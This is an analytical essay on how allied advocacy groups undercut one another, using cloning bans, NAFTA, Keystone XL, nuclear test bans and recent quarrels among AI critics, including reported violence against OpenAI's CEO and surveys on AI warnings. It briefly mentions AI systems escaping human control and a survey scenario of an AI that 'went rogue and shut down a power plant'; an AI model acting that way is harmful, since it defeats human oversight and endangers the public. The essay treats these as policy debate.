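In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding global treaty against reproductive cloning. The plan had broad support, but The Washington Times (2005) reports that it failed after the Bush administration fought to extend it to all cloning of human embryos. Costa Rica proposed a treaty against all human cloning, and 45 countries, including the United States, sponsored a resolution favoring a total ban. Belgium and 13 other countries sponsored a rival text that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research.

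The treaty committee never voted on either proposal in 2003. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, Iran moved on 6 November, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All 14 sponsors of Belgium's text voted for the motion, while the United States and Costa Rica voted against it. The Belgian side may have feared losing a vote on the proposals themselves.

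The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the camps were no closer when the year ended. In November 2004 Italy proposed a declaration in place of both treaties. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 member states voted for it. The non-binding declaration calls on countries to prohibit every kind of human cloning insofar as it is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Germany voted for it and France voted against. According to the United Nations report of the meeting, Belgium's representative regretted that the text had divided countries rather than uniting them. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* notes that Britain said the declaration would not affect its research.

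A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so supporters of the narrow version could have tried to negotiate one outside the United Nations. They would have given up the worldwide ban that France and Germany wanted, but the treaty would at least have bound the countries that already agreed.

### Other ways to write the ban

A moratorium on research cloning was the most promising compromise in the United States. In July 2002, all the members of President Bush's bioethics council supported a permanent ban on reproductive cloning, but they split over research cloning. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. A moratorium would have given left-wing critics what they asked for and abortion opponents several years to argue for more.

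A moratorium would have had a better chance in late 2001, when Daschle was still "uncomfortable with even cloning for research purposes". Brownback tried that autumn to attach a six-month moratorium on all cloning to a pensions bill. Instead he got a promise of a separate debate in the spring, which gave patients' groups time to organise. When he considered a two-year moratorium in June 2002, it was probably too late. By then, supporters of research cloning had the stronger position in the Senate and little reason to accept a delay. Seeking a moratorium earlier might have helped, though it would only have postponed the argument about embryos.

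Leon Kass, who chaired the council, later proposed different wording. He told Lopez (2004) that Congress should prohibit any attempt to conceive a child except by the union of egg and sperm. This would have banned reproductive cloning without mentioning research. Because the offence would have been the attempt to conceive a child, the law would not have needed to specify what to do with an embryo in a laboratory. Kass was still recommending this wording in 2008. The anti-abortion blog post *Leon Kass on Cloning* (2008) doubted that any text could satisfy "two groups who want two profoundly different things".

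Kass's wording avoids the main objection to the earlier narrow bills, but people who want to protect every embryo would still have had to accept a law that did not protect embryos used in research. In a 2003 article excerpted by Contemporary Thinkers, Kass wrote that Congress's failure cast "grave doubt on our ability to govern the unethical uses of biotechnology". New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) explains the failure more narrowly, saying that cloning and stem-cell research had been caught up in the abortion dispute from the start. The record supports the narrower explanation, since both chambers had enough votes for some kind of ban.

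The United States had no federal law against cloning a human being in 2015, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, and Congress does not seem to have passed one since. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed authority over reproductive cloning since 1997 and says that it is forbidden. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress has attached to its annual health spending bill since the mid-1990s, bars federal money for research that could harm or destroy a human embryo but does not restrict private money. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a guide from the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, shows that the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 both kept the amendment. In 2015, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, seven states clearly banned cloning for both reproduction and research, and ten banned reproductive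 cloning but permitted cloning for research.

### NAFTA and the environmental side agreement

The groups that fought NAFTA in 1993 were a blocking coalition. Unions feared that employers would move factories to Mexico. Environmental groups worried about pollution along the border and about trade panels overruling environmental laws. The consumer group Public Citizen opposed the treaty too.

Bill Clinton promised during his 1992 campaign to add side agreements on labor and the environment to NAFTA. *Assessing the NAFTA Side Agreements* (Smith, 1993) explains that they were meant to persuade reluctant Democrats. The three governments signed both on 14 September 1993. The environmental agreement set up a joint commission to encourage cooperation and examine complaints that a country was not enforcing its own environmental laws.

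Seven environmental organisations, named in Kelly's review of the side agreement, had told the administration in May what it would take to win their support. The World Wildlife Fund, the National Audubon Society, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the National Wildlife Federation endorsed the agreement the day after the signing, relying on its text and on reported verbal promises from the administration. The Nature Conservancy did not endorse it, nor did Defenders of Wildlife, which thought the added protections were too weak and publicly opposed NAFTA.

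The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace stayed opposed to NAFTA, along with Public Citizen, the Humane Society of the United States and about 300 grassroots groups, according to Animal People's *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement*. The AFL-CIO and most large unions, which did not think the labor agreement would protect their members' jobs, also stayed opposed. The House approved NAFTA on 17 November by 234 votes to 200, with 102 Democrats in favour. If 17 supporters had voted against it, the bill would have failed on a tie.

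The concession was a way to divide the opposition without changing the trade rules or giving the unions anything, as the model of separate concessions would predict. Its effect on the vote is harder to judge, because Clinton was also making deals with individual members of Congress. Smith, who wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought the side agreements had backfired by alienating supporters of free trade. But he was writing seven weeks before the vote, and 132 Republicans went on to support the treaty.

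The concession may also have exposed a split that already existed. Hogenboom (1995) found that environmental groups in Mexico, Canada and the United States all divided into moderate and critical camps. The Los Angeles Times (1993) called the American split a rift between purists and pragmatists. IISD's *NAFTA’s Environmental Record*, a later history from a sustainable-development institute, traces the split to beliefs about trade. Some groups opposed free trade under any circumstances, while others thought countries could have both free trade and a clean environment. The seven organisations had never committed to stopping NAFTA, so the five that endorsed the side agreement were not breaking a promise to the unions.

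A stronger side agreement might have won over more environmental groups. The Sierra Club objected, for example, that panels of trade experts would decide in secret whether environmental laws were disguised trade barriers. But fixing such problems would have left the unions even more isolated. The partners could have held the alliance together only by agreeing on joint conditions before May and promising that nobody would endorse NAFTA until the labor conditions were met too. The five organisations had little reason to make that promise if they expected to win most of what they wanted alone.

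### The Laborers and the Keystone XL pipeline

The Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006. It brings unions and environmental groups together to campaign for jobs in a cleaner economy. The Laborers' International Union of North America, whose members work in construction, joined in late 2008. Laskow's *Labor Pains, Evergreen* quotes the union's president, Terry O'Sullivan, telling a conference a few months later that companies had too long demanded "that we choose jobs or choose the earth".

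Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's oil sands into the United States. The Laborers wanted the construction work, while environmental groups wanted to stop the oil sands from expanding because of their effect on the climate. On 18 January 2012 the Obama administration refused the pipeline a permit, and several of the alliance's members, including unions, signed a statement supporting the decision. The Laborers left the alliance two days later.

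In its announcement, LIUNA (2012) said that it was "impossible" to stand beside such groups when construction workers faced 16 per cent unemployment. O'Sullivan called the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council "job killers", and was just as angry with unions whose members had "no jobs to gain or lose" on the project. But he praised the alliance's director and staff. He also repeated that his union still supported the demand that had brought the Laborers and the environmentalists together, a law to limit carbon emissions, which he described as the best way to create jobs and protect the planet.

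That demand had become less useful to the union. Laskow points out that by 2012 the climate bill had failed in Congress and the 2009 stimulus money had run out. In the model's terms, the Laborers had less to gain from staying and a new reason to leave. If Congress had passed the climate bill, leaving might have risked the union's influence over thousands of new jobs. O'Sullivan would still have been angry about the pipeline, but he might have kept the dispute inside the alliance.

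Daily Kos, relaying a report by Politico, notes that the BlueGreen Alliance took no position on Keystone XL. That neutrality did not keep the Laborers in the alliance, because they objected to what other members did in their own names. The alliance could have asked members to stay silent on projects that mattered to another member's jobs, but the Sierra Club was unlikely to agree to drop one of the environmental movement's most prominent campaigns. There was also little room for compromise, because the government either grants a permit or refuses it. A promise of similar work on other projects might have persuaded the union to stay, but neither the alliance nor its environmental members could guarantee that.

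The split extended beyond the alliance to the AFL-CIO. In February 2013, the Laborers, electrical workers and Teamsters were pressing the federation to endorse the pipeline, while a transport union strongly opposed it, according to *The AFL-CIO and Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013) on LAWCHA, a labor historians' site. The federation passed a resolution that stopped short of an outright endorsement. The Associated Press, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Labor Civil War*, described a decades-old conflict between union leaders who put jobs first and those closer to progressive causes. Data centers have since divided unions in a similar way.

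The BlueGreen Alliance carried on without the Laborers. Its remaining members campaigned for stricter fuel-economy standards and repairs to leaking gas pipes, and in 2022 they backed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy and American manufacturing. The Laborers remained angry about the pipeline. When President Biden cancelled the pipeline's permit on his first day in office in January 2021, O'Sullivan called the decision "insulting and disappointing" (quoted in Ramirez, 2021, *Canceling Keystone Kills Union Jobs*).

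## How can one ally's account of the harm weaken another's?

When the Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance, they wanted a pipeline that environmental groups wanted to stop. Allies can also damage each other while asking for the same thing. Each partner tells the public what the harm is, and one account can make another seem less believable, urgent or respectable.

One ally's account of the harm can weaken another's in four ways. The first is contradiction, where one account denies a premise that the other depends on. The second is competition, where both accounts may be true but one draws attention away from the other. The third is partial remedy, where opponents fix the more visible harm and leave the other in place. The fourth is discredit, where critics blame every partner for one partner's error or misconduct. A group whose allies contradict it needs a different response from a group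 whose allies only draw attention away from it, and the people in the best-known quarrel among AI's critics confused these two problems.

### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. To justify the pause, it asked whether people should automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", risk losing control of civilization, or let machines flood their information channels with propaganda. More than 31,000 people signed.

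To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the institute cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and listed harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data without permission, synthetic media spread, and a few people gained more power.

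The case for the pause depended on AI systems becoming powerful enough to escape control, and the reply contradicted it by denying that this was a serious prospect. The two sides also blamed different things. Bender and her colleagues argued that describing software as a mind hides the responsibility of the people who build it. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted the workers, artists and migrants whom AI already affects to have a say. A six-month pause in training would not have brought about either change.

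Mitchell also complained about motives in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She thought the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk had signed the letter.

The extinction statement two months later made such suspicions easier to hold. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, and Goudarzi (2023) introduced it as a warning from "industry professionals". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and a former Google researcher, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*. In a speech in Berlin that June, she said there was "no evidence" that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence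 "or ever will be" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*).

Whittaker made one claim about evidence and another about motive. A company might well gain from saying its product could end the world, because that makes the product sound powerful, but the account could still be true. And while that motive might explain why Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, it doesn't explain why about 200 people marched on his company's offices three years later to ask him to stop.

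Opponents of regulation found the dispute useful. In the week of Whittaker's speech, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also called the extinction camp's position "non-scientific" and warned that the rules it wanted could create a cartel of government-approved AI companies. Meyer points out that Andreessen agreed with many critics of the technology industry about extinction, but concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible. If a union witness tells a legislature that chatbots cannot do her members' jobs, and a safety researcher tells it that AI will soon outperform everyone, an industry lobbyist can quote each to rebut the other.

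### What the safety side answered

The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype on the day of the critics' reply. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it argued that AI systems could already compete with people at a wide range of tasks and that no natural law prevented them from going further. It conceded that it might be wrong, but thought the implications would be profound if it was right.

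It also addressed readers who still thought human-level AI was hype. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model meant to design drugs could design biochemical weapons, and a recent news report described a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot. These examples were more useful for building a coalition than the argument about natural law, because readers could accept them without believing in superintelligence.

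When asked about present harms, the institute called bias, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning" and said that these and the longer-term dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US standards on managing AI risks. This is a reasonable answer to people who worry that one harm will draw attention away from the other, but it does much less to persuade people who think one of the harms is imaginary.

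The two sides agreed more on policy than on premises. The institute's letter also asked for outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarking. Audits would be useful whichever side was right about AI's abilities, because an independent test will expose exaggerated claims about what a system can do and may also show that a system is more dangerous than its company admits. But the pause was the letter's main demand, and it depended most on the premise that the critics rejected.

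The way the institute wrote the letter probably made things worse. Its staff consulted AI experts, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI non-profits while writing it. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. People who disagreed with how it framed the harm could only refuse to sign or criticise it in public.

### What has changed since 2023

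In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 went further in this direction. Whittaker endorsed it, along with Bengio, Russell and the Future of Life Institute's founders. TAG24 named her as one of the declaration's prominent supporters.

The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, a threat Whittaker had dismissed in 2023. But it does not mention extinction, and several of its principles match her earlier complaints. It would require companies to be "clear, accurate and honest" about what their systems can do, which would also address concerns about AI hype. It also opposes AI monopolies and undue corporate influence over regulation. Whittaker had warned in a Thomson Reuters Foundation interview, published by the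 Malay Mail (2023), that the industry might gain too much influence over AI regulation, and said that a handful of companies arguably had more power than many countries.

Whittaker's endorsement shows that the two camps can endorse the same text, not that they now agree about superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still object to companies racing to build it. Whittaker is also only one of the 2023 critics, and signatories only had to agree with the spirit of the principles.

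Brian Merchant's remark that Sanders's warnings about human survival alienated some of the labor left is one sign that the contradiction remains. He also told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI less as a new kind of technology than as the latest form of automation or surveillance. This is one journalist's impression of a large movement, and he did not say how many people felt this way. But it suggests that Sanders can lose some support by adding a second reason for a demand, even if he keeps the first.

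### Can AI be hype and still take jobs?

The labor left's position can look inconsistent because it holds that AI is mostly hype but could also replace millions of workers. If AI can replace that many, the companies' claims about its power are less exaggerated than the labor left suggests. Whether the two beliefs conflict depends on how many jobs are at stake and how good a system has to be to take them.

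An AI system can replace a worker without being as good at the job. Suppose a customer-service worker costs an employer $50,000 a year and does work worth $70,000, while an AI system costs $5,000 and does work worth only $40,000. The employer gains $20,000 from the worker and $35,000 from the system, and so replaces the worker with something much worse. Managers might also fire people because they believed a sales pitch, in which case the hype itself would eliminate jobs, though some might return once the system failed. Merchant told Understanding AI that employers already use AI to replace tasks where they can, make working conditions worse and watch their staff, which is consistent with this account.

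| How capable AI becomes | What employers could do | Could AI escape human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than most workers, but cheap | Cut some jobs and make others worse | Very unlikely |
| As good as workers at many tasks | Cut jobs across many occupations | Disputed |
| Better than people at nearly everything | Do without nearly all workers | Possible, and the main fear of extinction researchers |

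People who think AI is hype can fear the outcomes in the first row, and perhaps some in the second, without contradicting themselves. They would contradict themselves by predicting that AI will take nearly every job, because that would require the abilities they say it will never have. A union leader who makes that prediction has accepted much of the safety camp's premise, although she may still doubt that such systems would turn on people or escape control.

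Campaigners can often avoid the problem by choosing their claims carefully. Sanders accused the richest people on Earth of wanting to replace human workers, which could be true even if replacing them turns out to be impossible. Critics who complain of "hype" may mean only that companies oversell their current products, and they can still expect the products of ten years' time to be dangerous. But the belief that AI will never be much more capable than it is today conflicts with the case for fearing extinction, however carefully either is worded.

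### Competition for attention

Whittaker made a different complaint in her interview with the Thomson Reuters Foundation. She thought predictions of doom overshadowed harms that researchers such as Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had spent years documenting, including racial bias in facial recognition. She could be right even if extinction were a real danger, because journalists, legislators or the public could still give it too much of their limited attention.

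Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people in the safety camp have long had the opposite fear, that everyday concerns would take attention away from extinction risk and might push it out of legislation altogether. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at Humans First, disagreed. He thinks people are feeling social and economic problems now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films.

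Both camps could be right about different audiences. In the spring of 2023, open letters from famous scientists and executives put catastrophic risk on front pages, where Whittaker saw it crowd out other harms. Among the general public, extinction came last in the Seismic Foundation's poll and, according to Transformer, in every demographic group. A campaigner who wants voters to worry about extinction therefore has little attention to lose, and might gain some by joining people who already have an audience.

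One warning can also draw attention to another. The Malay Mail article covered Whittaker's case for privacy law and labor organising partly because she was responding to the previous week's extinction statement. It also mentioned underpaid data workers in Kenya, the environmental cost of computing, and recent demands by Hollywood writers and actors for limits on AI at work. The Future of Life Institute claimed that its letter had added momentum to other efforts, such as a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about new GPT models and a call by UNESCO for an ethical framework. The institute had an interest in claiming this, and a single article is weak evidence, but both suggest that attention to AI can grow as well as shift between warnings.

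Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether reading about one danger makes people less concerned about another. These experiments cannot show what happens in a legislature, where some resources are limited. A committee has only so many hearing days, and a sponsor who needs two more votes may have to drop a section of the bill. If that section covers catastrophic risk, the safety group loses a provision it wanted, even if every voter has become more worried about AI.

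### Fallout and the test ban

A partial remedy is a real win for the group whose concern was most visible. Opponents can remove the harm that most people noticed, and the public may then lose interest in the harm that remains. Unlike a separate concession, this does not require anyone to accept an offer or leave the coalition.

Campaigners against nuclear testing warned of two harms, radioactive fallout and the arms race. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll showered radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Over the following years, parents learned that their milk and their children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. Each test also contributed to the arms race by helping a country build better weapons. Groups such as SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, used both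 arguments, and a ban on all testing would have dealt with both harms.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on such a ban, mainly because they disagreed about how many on-site inspections were needed to catch secret underground tests. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. To win over the military, the Kennedy administration promised a vigorous programme of underground testing.

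| | Nuclear tests up to the end of 1963 | Nuclear tests from 1964 onward |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 350 | About 680, the last in 1992 |
| Soviet Union | About 220 | About 490, the last in 1990 |

The treaty ended most fallout, although France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the two superpowers together carried out about twice as many tests after 1963 as before, and the American average rose from about 18 a year to about 24. Most of the later bombs were smaller, but scientists still used them to develop new warheads.

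Once nuclear testing moved underground, campaigners against the arms race lost their most frightening argument, because sealed underground explosions do not usually contaminate milk with radioactive fallout. The mass movement shrank after 1963, though the Vietnam War also drew many of its activists away. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

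The arms-race campaigners still had reason to accept the treaty, because with the inspection dispute unresolved, the likely alternative in 1963 was more testing in the open air. Much of their public support had come from fear of fallout, so some of the support they lost had never been about the arms race. They might have done better to consider early on what they would say if the tests went underground, and to give people reasons to oppose the arms race that did not depend on fallout.

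### Moving the missiles out of the suburbs

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptor missiles meant to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued that an attacker could fool such defences with decoys, and other critics expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. Most of the public paid little attention until the army began choosing sites on the edges of Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Residents did not want nuclear warheads near their homes. Some physicists who opposed the system for other reasons encouraged the residents by warning that a warhead could explode by accident.

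On 14 March 1969, President Nixon dealt with the residents' complaint by replacing Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment but would first protect missile bases in Montana and North Dakota. Few people lived near these sites, so the suburban protests lost their main reason for continuing.

The move also partly answered the arms-race objection. Defending cities could make the Soviet Union fear losing its ability to retaliate, whereas defending missile silos was less threatening. Many senators still doubted that Safeguard would work or be worth its cost, and they feared that the government would later expand it to the cities. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to deny the system money. A tie was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Agnew also voted against it.

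So the wider objection survived the loss of suburban support, but it was not strong enough to stop Safeguard. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two sites each, which they reduced to one in 1974. The United States finished its site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976. The treaty was closer to what the scientists had wanted than to what the suburban residents had asked for. But it is not clear evidence that the scientists won the argument, because Nixon had used Safeguard as a bargaining chip and the Soviet leaders had their own reasons to accept limits.

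The opponents of Safeguard had advantages that opponents of underground testing lacked after 1963. Their experts could make a detailed case that did not depend on local fears, and those experts already had senators' attention. Congress also had to vote on money for the system repeatedly, which gave opponents several chances to fight it while the dispute was still fresh.

AI companies could offer similar remedies. A developer who moves a data center away from houses helps the neighbors in roughly the way Nixon helped the suburbs, but doesn't address the safety campaigner's objection. A law that keeps teenagers off companion chatbots would help parents a great deal, but companies could keep training more powerful models. Before a safety group puts most of its effort into promoting an ally's account of the harm, it could check whether it would still have a public argument if someone fixed the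 ally's problem.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which the company said he had threatened to burn down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. The charges were still unproven on 8 July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

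The suspect had written about extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes six long posts he published between January and March, including one called "A Eulogy for Man", in which he praised people willing to kill for their ideas. He had also joined the public online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence.

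That was enough to involve PauseAI. Some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist, and The Decoder itself at first described him as an apparent follower of the group. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that PauseAI and a second protest group, Stop AI, were facing questions about the attack. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the violence "unequivocally" and said the suspect had posted 34 messages in about two years and had no other role in the group.

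PauseAI could give such a precise answer because it had kept the messages and a record of the warning. A moderator had begun deleting his posts, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when they realised investigators might need them. If the moderator had finished, the group might have seemed to be hiding something.

Other safety organisations also responded quickly. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Transformer found some people outside the safety camp joking about the attack on Reddit and Instagram, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. Safety groups that want allies among people angry at billionaires may therefore have to answer for some of those people.

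The blame could spread to critics whose complaints had nothing to do with extinction. Altman at first linked the attack to a critical New Yorker profile of him, which he called "incendiary", but he later withdrew the word as a bad choice after a difficult day. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) discussed the attack alongside a general backlash over jobs, mental health and war, and mentioned families who were suing AI companies over relatives' deaths. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, compared the violence with the Industrial Revolution, a period known for workers who broke machines. The article also covered gunfire at the house two days later, but the two people police arrested over it reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

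After the attack, Altman called the fear of AI "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while the debate continued. That request is still a problem for groups that believe AI could kill everyone, because their central claim will sound extreme however calmly they make it.

The Center for AI Safety had already faced this problem. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs around the country the "proper reaction" to the companies' race. Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. He and several of the center's staff later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so an organisation's staff can evidently sign the same text as someone it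 would not keep as its spokesman.

It is harder to say whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have described a threat to civilisation for decades without prompting the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. It also argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence. According to The Decoder, PauseAI made a similar point after the attack, warning that people with legitimate concerns and no peaceful channel for them may act alone. PauseAI has an interest in that conclusion, and if the charges are true, access to its forum did not stop the suspect.

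## Do experiments show that one warning about AI weakens another?

Meredith Whittaker complained in 2023 that predictions of doom overshadowed the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested whether this happens among readers, with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause it, but did not consistently make them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments tested whether the warnings compete for attention, not what happens when allies contradict or discredit each other, or when opponents fix one harm and leave another.

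### What the Zurich experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, the second's covered its immediate harms, and the third's covered its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three groups would read similar prose.

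The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely each harm is within ten years, and how much impact it would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing.

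| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
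| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually take a P value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably fall below that threshold by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this.

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports Whittaker's complaint, and it just misses the threshold. The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A large loss of concern is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans like those in the sample. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because half the participants in Study 2 were British and each person rated one harm of each kind rather than all of them.

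The ratings also suggest that extinction is a hard subject for campaigners more because people doubt it will happen than because they doubt it would be serious. In Study 3, participants thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones, and thought AI was less capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both about the same.

The experiments are limited because each person read only one set of headlines, saw no reply from a political opponent, and answered only one survey. The earlier studies also asked about petitions and AI policy, but the article mainly covers capability, likelihood and impact, so it provides little evidence about whether a frightening headline changes support for a rule.

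Some readers have concluded more than the evidence supports. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, adds that the finding counts against individuals being distracted, but that funders and regulators could still neglect present harms.

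### Which warning moves people most?

A reader can accept two warnings about AI and still be more likely to act on one than the other. Several organisations that have compared warnings in this way want tighter rules on AI, so their choice of which messages to test and which outcomes to measure needs some scrutiny.

The Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and, in each set, picked the messages most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

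Jobs came first on average and existential risk last. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so wording mattered less. Inequality, the theme closest to concentrated power, was in the weaker half, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it most strongly. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes, so Transformer's report that it came last in every demographic group overstates the result.

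This method forces people to choose, so it ranks the messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, one would still come last. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who cared about jobs rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, compared warnings about AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, participants read about one kind of harm and then said how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would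 act, or that the warning had no effect. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in both countries, but the American test had no environmental message, so it can't show whether the environment would have come first there too. Social Change Lab raised money for its AI message testing through the Manifund page *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, where it acknowledged that messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilise anyone outside them. Its founder's extensive work with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion is relevant to a result that puts environmental harm first, but it is no reason to reject a preregistered trial.

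Neither test held the rule constant and varied only the harm. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, came closer in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked whether companies should face "major financial fines or penalties" in five situations.

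| What the AI system did | Support for major fines or penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for penalties was almost exactly as high when a system escaped control as when one led to a child's suicide. This can be reconciled with the message tests because the question asked people to suppose that the harm had already happened, so they did not have to judge whether it was likely. The result also fits the Zurich ratings, in which participants rated catastrophe low on likelihood but not on impact.

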